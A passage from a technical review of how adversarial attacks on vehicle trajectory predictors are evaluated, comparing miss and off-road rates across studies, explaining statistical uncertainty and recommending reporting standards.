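SA-Attack reports a miss rate of 9% under attack, while the leaderboard reports a clean rate of 70%. Comparing the two directly would wrongly suggest that the attack made the predictor much better.

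### What could explain the gap

The number of modes explains little of the gap in miss rate. On the leaderboard, scoring ten modes instead of five lowers the miss rate of Trajectron++ only to 57%, and AdvDO probably also scored five. SA-Attack and DTP-Attack report the lowest miss rates even though they score only the most probable mode, which cannot lower the miss rate for the same forecasts.

Scoring only one mode could explain the low off-road rate in those two papers, because the paths that leave the road may mostly be improbable ones. The leaderboard counts whole paths, but AdvDO may have counted points, which could explain its rate. A path-level rate of 25% would then become 7.9% if about four of the twelve points in each off-road path were off the road. Counting points could not by itself reduce 25% to 0.3%, because every off-road path has at least one of its twelve points off the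 road, so the share of points would be at least 25%/12, or about 2.1%.

The miss threshold in SA-Attack and DTP-Attack is almost certainly above 2 m, since their distance errors don't fit a 2 m rule. AdvDO does not state a threshold either, but its figures are compatible with 2 m if its test cases differ from the leaderboard's. AdvDO used the validation scenes and does not say which vehicles it scored in each. The same average ADE can occur with very different miss rates. For example, 100 cases average 1.88 m if 70 are misses with an ADE of 2.3 m and 30 are hits with an ADE of 0.9 m, or if 35 are misses with an ADE of 4.0 m and 65 are hits with an ADE of 0.74 m. A test set with many parked cars and a few very hard cases would have fewer misses for the same average.

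The scenarios in SA-Attack and DTP-Attack may also be easier. A single mode normally has a much larger error than the best of five, but their single-mode ADE is only 0.11 m above the leaderboard's best-of-five figure.

Differences between versions of the model are probably too small to matter much. In AdvDO, removing the map from Trajectron++ raised the miss rate by 6 percentage points and the off-road rate by less than 2. Separate implementations of another predictor, Multipath, had five-mode miss rates on nuScenes of 75% in Deo and Trivedi's comparison, 78% in that of Messaoud and colleagues, and 84% in a test by Boulton and colleagues.

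AdvDO's miss rate could result from a different threshold or a different mix of vehicles, but the paper does not give enough detail to tell which.

### How the attack studies differ

Under attack, the rates also depend on what the attacker may change:

| Study | What changes | Budget | Realism check | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Past positions | 1 m per position | Limits on speed and acceleration | 100 scenarios per dataset |
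| AdvDO | Past acceleration and curvature | Penalty with a 1 m tolerance | Vehicle model | 150 scenes |
| SA-Attack | Past positions | 1 m, before the steering simulation | Simulated steering | 100 scenarios per dataset |
| DTP-Attack | Past positions | None; the attack has a preset error target | Vehicle model, for directional attacks | 100 scenarios per dataset |
| EL-Attack | Past path, through a neural network | No distance stated | Counts of impossible and dangerous-looking paths | 250 tests |
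| Abouelazm and colleagues | Road layout | 18 versions of each of three bends | Scene Attack's method | 100 scenes |

The same studies score the forecasts in different ways:

| Study | Modes scored | Miss rule | Off-road unit | Rates without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Most probable | No miss rate | No off-road rate | None |
| AdvDO | Not stated, probably five | Threshold not stated | Not stated | Both |
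| SA-Attack | Most probable | Threshold not stated | Whole paths | Both |
| DTP-Attack | Most probable | Threshold not stated | Not stated | Both |
| EL-Attack | Not stated | No miss rate | Apparently one verdict per test | Off-road rate for one of three predictors |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | Apparently all six | Miss rate on ordinary scenes only | Paths and points | Both |

No study that reports a miss rate under attack in these tables gives its threshold.

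In EL-Attack, Bai and colleagues report that 14.4% of VectorNet's forecasts left the road under their attack. They do not report the clean rate, so readers cannot tell how much the attack increased it. For a third predictor, Traj-LLM, they report both rates, 0% without the attack and 7.6% with it.

Three of their baseline ADE and FDE pairs also match pairs in AdvDO exactly. Their figures for "search" on VectorNet, 2.34 and 4.78 m, are the same as AdvDO's for "search" on AgentFormer with a map. Their results for the corrected attack, search\*, on VectorNet (1.88 and 3.89 m) and TNT (1.93 and 4.26 m) match AdvDO's for AgentFormer and Trajectron++. AdvDO tested different predictors on a different dataset, with forecasts twice as long. Six figures are very unlikely to match by chance, so readers should not treat these rows as independent measurements.

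Shared code would remove many of these differences. In *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues note that papers calculate the same metric differently, for instance by including different parts of a dataset, and that even slight differences can greatly affect the results. Their software runs every chosen combination of dataset, attack, predictor and metric under the same conditions. It includes 12 datasets, as well as attacks on both positions and controls. Users still choose how to split the data and when in each scene the forecast starts, so two papers that use STEP are comparable only if they also publish those settings.

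### What recent papers report

Several recent studies report neither miss rate nor off-road rate. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests three models that predict a test car's own path at three crossings in Ingolstadt. Without an attack, every model had an ADE and FDE below 0.08 m. A simple one-step attack raised the mean FDE by 1.8 to 2.9 m, and a stronger iterative attack raised it by up to about 8 m. The models differed in robustness even though their clean accuracy was similar.

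Mohan and colleagues report only ADE and FDE, so a reader cannot tell how many forecasts failed. Their perturbation budget is also hard to interpret because it is 0.05 for each of the model's 97 inputs, which have different units. It allows a change of 5 cm in another car's position, 0.05 m/s in its speed and, if headings are in radians, about 3° in its direction. The attack can also change the inputs that indicate whether another vehicle is present.

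Schumann and colleagues report only ADE in their 2026 study of smoothing as a defence. For Trajectron++ on the driving-simulator dataset L-GAP, the best smoothing setting lowered ADE under attack from 2.06 to 2.02 m at a 1 m budget. This change in ADE does not show whether the number of misses fell, rose or stayed the same.

Reporting results at several perturbation budgets can show when an attack is too weak. For the predictor ADAPT on L-GAP, with one form of smoothing, ADE was 1.51 m at a 0.25 m budget, 1.56 m at 0.5 m and 1.43 m at 1 m. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the worst-case error cannot fall as the budget grows. The attack at 1 m must therefore have missed more damaging perturbations, which a reader could not detect from the 1 m result alone.

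Other studies measure the effect on the self-driving car. In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Han and colleagues misled a car's laser scanner so that a parked vehicle seemed about to pull out. They report the distance between the parked vehicle's predicted path and the car's planned path, the change in the plan, and a collision rate.

Bai and colleagues rank attacks mainly by a success rate that they take from another paper and do not define. Unlike most recent attack studies, *DTP-Attack* reports both the miss rate and the off-road rate.

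### How much 100 scenes can show

A rate from a small sample is imprecise. If a predictor misses in a share $p$ of $N$ independent cases, an approximate 95% interval for its true miss rate (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 9 misses in 100 cases, the interval is about 5% to 16%. For no misses in 100 cases, it is 0% to 3.7%, so a reported miss rate of 0% does not show that the predictor never misses. Estimating a rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 cases.

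Yu and colleagues tested their attack on 50 hand-picked scenes. Its collision rate of 64% has a confidence interval of about 50% to 76%, and even this assumes a random sample. With 5, 10, 15 and 20 candidate solutions in the search, the collision rate was 50%, 64%, 44% and 68%, respectively. A larger search should not do worse, so these swings are probably due to chance.

Forecasts from the same scene are also less informative than the same number from different scenes. If ten vehicles are stuck in the same traffic jam, a predictor will probably be right about all of them. In the extreme case where the vehicles in a scene are either all hits or all misses, 1,000 forecasts from 100 scenes are only as informative as one forecast from each scene. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole scenes. They draw 100 scenes at random with replacement, recompute the rate, and do this many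 times to see how much the rate varies.

### Relative and absolute changes

SA-Attack raised the off-road rate of Trajectron++ with a map about sevenfold, from 0.3% to 2.2%, but this added only 19 off-road forecasts per 1,000. The same attack only doubled the miss rate of GRIP++ on nuScenes, from 21% to 42%, but this added 210 misses per 1,000 forecasts.

The size of a relative change also depends on which outcome is counted. A rise in the off-road rate from 0.3% to 2.2% is the same result as a fall in drivable area compliance from 99.7% to 97.8%, but the off-road rate increases by a factor of about seven while compliance falls by only about 2%.

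A ratio is also very uncertain when the clean rate is low. If the clean rate of 0.3% came from 3 off-road forecasts in 1,000, its 95% interval would be 0.1% to 0.9%. Even if the attacked rate of 2.2% were exact, the increase could be from 2.5-fold to about 22-fold. Reporting both rates and the number of cases lets readers calculate whichever comparison they need.

### Misses that become hits

The change in miss rate is a net figure:

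$$\text{MR}_{\text{attacked}} - \text{MR}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{n_{\text{hit}\to\text{miss}} - n_{\text{miss}\to\text{hit}}}{N}$$

A perturbation can correct a forecast by accident. If a predictor wrongly expects a car to go straight, a shift to the left may produce a correct forecast of a left turn. Suppose two attacks each raise the number of misses from 20 to 30 in 100 scenes:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
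|---|---|---|
| Misses without an attack | 20 | 20 |
| Hits that became misses | 10 | 25 |
| Misses that became hits | 0 | 15 |
| Misses under attack | 30 | 30 |

Attack B ruins 25 of the 80 correct forecasts (31%), while attack A ruins only 10 (12.5%). Their attacked miss rates are the same.

Published rates only give limits on how many cases changed outcome under perturbation. In AdvDO, the miss rate of Trajectron++ with a map rose from 35.1% to 57.2%. The share of all cases that went from hit to miss is therefore at least 22.1%, if no miss became a hit, and at most 57.2%, if every original miss became a hit.

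The strength of the statistical evidence also depends on how many forecasts change in each direction. Suppose the rise in miss rate from 2% to 9% under SA-Attack came from 100 independent forecasts. If seven hits became misses and nothing else changed, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁷ = 1.6%. If nine hits became misses and both original misses became hits, the probability would be 6.5%. Only the first result would be significant at the usual 5% level, although the published rates would be the same in both cases.

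### ControlledShifts: testing on unusual recorded traffic

In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) object to adversarial tests in general. They argue that the attacking vehicle's behaviour is artificial, so a larger error may reflect implausible motion rather than a weakness in the predictor. They instead test predictors on unusual traffic from existing recordings.

This objection is strongest for attacks that produce impossible paths. Bai and colleagues found that 62% of the paths from "search" against VectorNet violated their limits. The objection is weaker for attacks that use a vehicle model. Recorded traffic also may not contain a predictor's worst case, which an attack searches for.

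ControlledShifts uses about 45,000 scenarios from Waymo's dataset. It trains each predictor on ordinary scenarios and holds back about 15% that are unusual in one respect. One test holds back scenarios that require the self-driving car to watch several potential conflicts, and another, unusual road layouts. A third takes scenes with many irrelevant road users and deletes those users, so this test also uses scenes that never occurred.

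The paper combines five error measures, including the miss rate, into two scores. For an error measure $m$, a predictor $p$ and a reference $r$, both scores use the ratio

$$\sqrt{\frac{m^{(r)}_{\text{seen}}}{m^{(p)}_{\text{seen}}} \cdot \frac{m^{(r)}_{\text{unseen}}}{m^{(p)}_{\text{unseen}}}}$$

where "seen" means new scenarios similar to the training data and "unseen" means the unusual ones. Each score is the average of this ratio over the five measures. For the quality score, the reference is a simple predictor that sees neither the map nor other road users. For the stability score, it is the same predictor trained and tested on a random split of the data. Values above 1 are better than the reference.

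On the scenarios with potential conflicts, the simple predictor's miss rates were 64.3% (seen) and 68.7% (unseen), and Wayformer's were 37.4% and 37.8%. The miss-rate ratio is $\sqrt{(64.3/37.4)(68.7/37.8)} = 1.77$. Wayformer's overall quality score was much higher, at 3.26, because three of the five measures are distance errors, with ratios between 4.3 and 5.0. Its collision ratio was 0.87, so it did worse than the simple predictor on the measure most closely related to safety.

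Navarro and colleagues point out that Wayformer falls below the simple predictor on collisions, and that relative degradation alone can mislead. On the same scenarios, AutoBot's collision rate rose by 45%, from 2.2% to 3.2%, and MTR's rose by 28%, from 5.5% to 7.0%. AutoBot had the larger relative increase but the smaller absolute increase and the lower final rate.

The scores could be applied to the miss rate and off-road rate under attack, since both are error measures. "Seen" and "unseen" would become clean and attacked, and the stability reference would be the predictor's own clean rate. The ratio for stability then simplifies to $\sqrt{m_{\text{clean}}/m_{\text{attacked}}}$. Applied to AdvDO's results with maps, this gives:

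| Predictor | Miss rate (%) | Off-road rate (%) | Stability | Quality, relative to Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 28.2 → 44.0 | 4.7 → 10.4 | 0.736 | 1.44 |
| Trajectron++ | 35.1 → 57.2 | 7.9 → 15.9 | 0.744 | 1.00 |

Trajectron++ scores slightly better on stability than AgentFormer, although its rates are higher both with and without the attack. AgentFormer scores better on quality, so a paper using this method would need to report both scores.

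Ratios work badly for rates near zero. SA-Attack reports a clean miss rate of 0% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape, so the model's stability on that measure would be zero whether the attacked rate was 1% or 100%. If the attacked rate were zero, the ratio would be undefined or infinite.

The scores would not make results from different papers comparable either, because a ratio still depends on how each paper defines a miss. In the DTP-Attack paper, GRIP++ has 2.7 times the clean miss rate of Trajectron++ on Apolloscape (8% against 3%). In the SA-Attack paper, the same ratio is undefined because Trajectron++ has a clean miss rate of 0%, against 2% for GRIP++. ControlledShifts does not state the distance at which a forecast counts as a miss.

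### What to report

Some of the necessary details are already conventional, either because the benchmarks fix them or because most attack studies give them:

- The dataset, the split and the number of scenes, because rates depend on the traffic and small samples are imprecise.
- The number of modes scored and how the researchers chose them, because extra modes can only lower a best-of-$k$ miss rate.
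- The miss threshold and whether it applies at every step or only at the end. Without these, a miss rate of 2% may mean that forecasts are accurate or that the limit is loose.
- Whether the off-road rate counts points, paths or scenes, because the same forecasts can score 5%, 20% or 100%.
- The perturbation budget, with its units and whether it limits each coordinate, each position or the whole path.
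- Clean and attacked results side by side, with ADE and FDE, because the rates do not show how large the errors are.

Papers less often report how large the perturbations are and whether a vehicle could drive the perturbed paths, but *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* argues that researchers must consider both alongside error measures. A paper should therefore report the average shift that the attack actually used and whether its rates include undrivable paths.

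The remaining items are recommendations that follow from the problems above, not existing standards:

- State which vehicles the test includes and how many forecasts each rate covers. The mix of vehicles may explain much of the gap for Trajectron++.
- Name the version of the predictor, including whether it uses a map.
- Say where the road boundary comes from and how many of the true paths leave it. Errors in the map can make a perfect forecast count as off-road.
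- Describe what the attack maximises, how long it searches and when it stops. An attack with a preset error target may stop just below or just above the miss threshold.
- Test several budgets, because an error that falls as the budget grows reveals a weak search.
- Say which future the forecasts are scored against, and whether the attack can change the vehicle's current position and speed. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether some of the misses are reasonable forecasts of a different manoeuvre.
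- Pass unmodified inputs through the same processing as perturbed ones, so that the comparison isolates the attack.
- Count the changes in both directions and give an interval that allows for several forecasts from the same scene.

A complete result might read as follows. The predictor and all the numbers are invented:

> Predictor P uses a map and two seconds of history to forecast six seconds. The test set is 1,000 moving vehicles from 150 nuScenes validation scenes. A white-box attack changed past positions to maximise the ADE of the closest of five modes, using 100 rounds and five random starts. It could shift each position by up to 0.5 m, and the mean shift was 0.31 m. The current position, speed and heading stayed fixed, and every path passed a vehicle model. Unmodified histories went through the same processing. Forecasts were scored against the recorded future. Under attack, minADE₅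 rose from 1.90 to 2.60 m and minFDE₅ from 3.90 to 5.40 m. The miss rate, which counts a miss when the best of five paths is off by 2 m or more at any step, rose from 40.0% to 55.0%, an increase of 15.0 points (95% interval 11 to 19); 190 hits became misses and 40 misses became hits. The off-road rate, which is the share of all 5,000 paths with any point outside the nuScenes drivable area, rose from 6.0% to 9.0%, an increase of 3.0 points (95% interval 1.8 to 4.2); 180 paths left the road and 30 returned to it. The off-road rate of the true paths was 0.4%. The intervals come from resampling scenes. The appendix gives results for budgets of 0.25 and 1 m.
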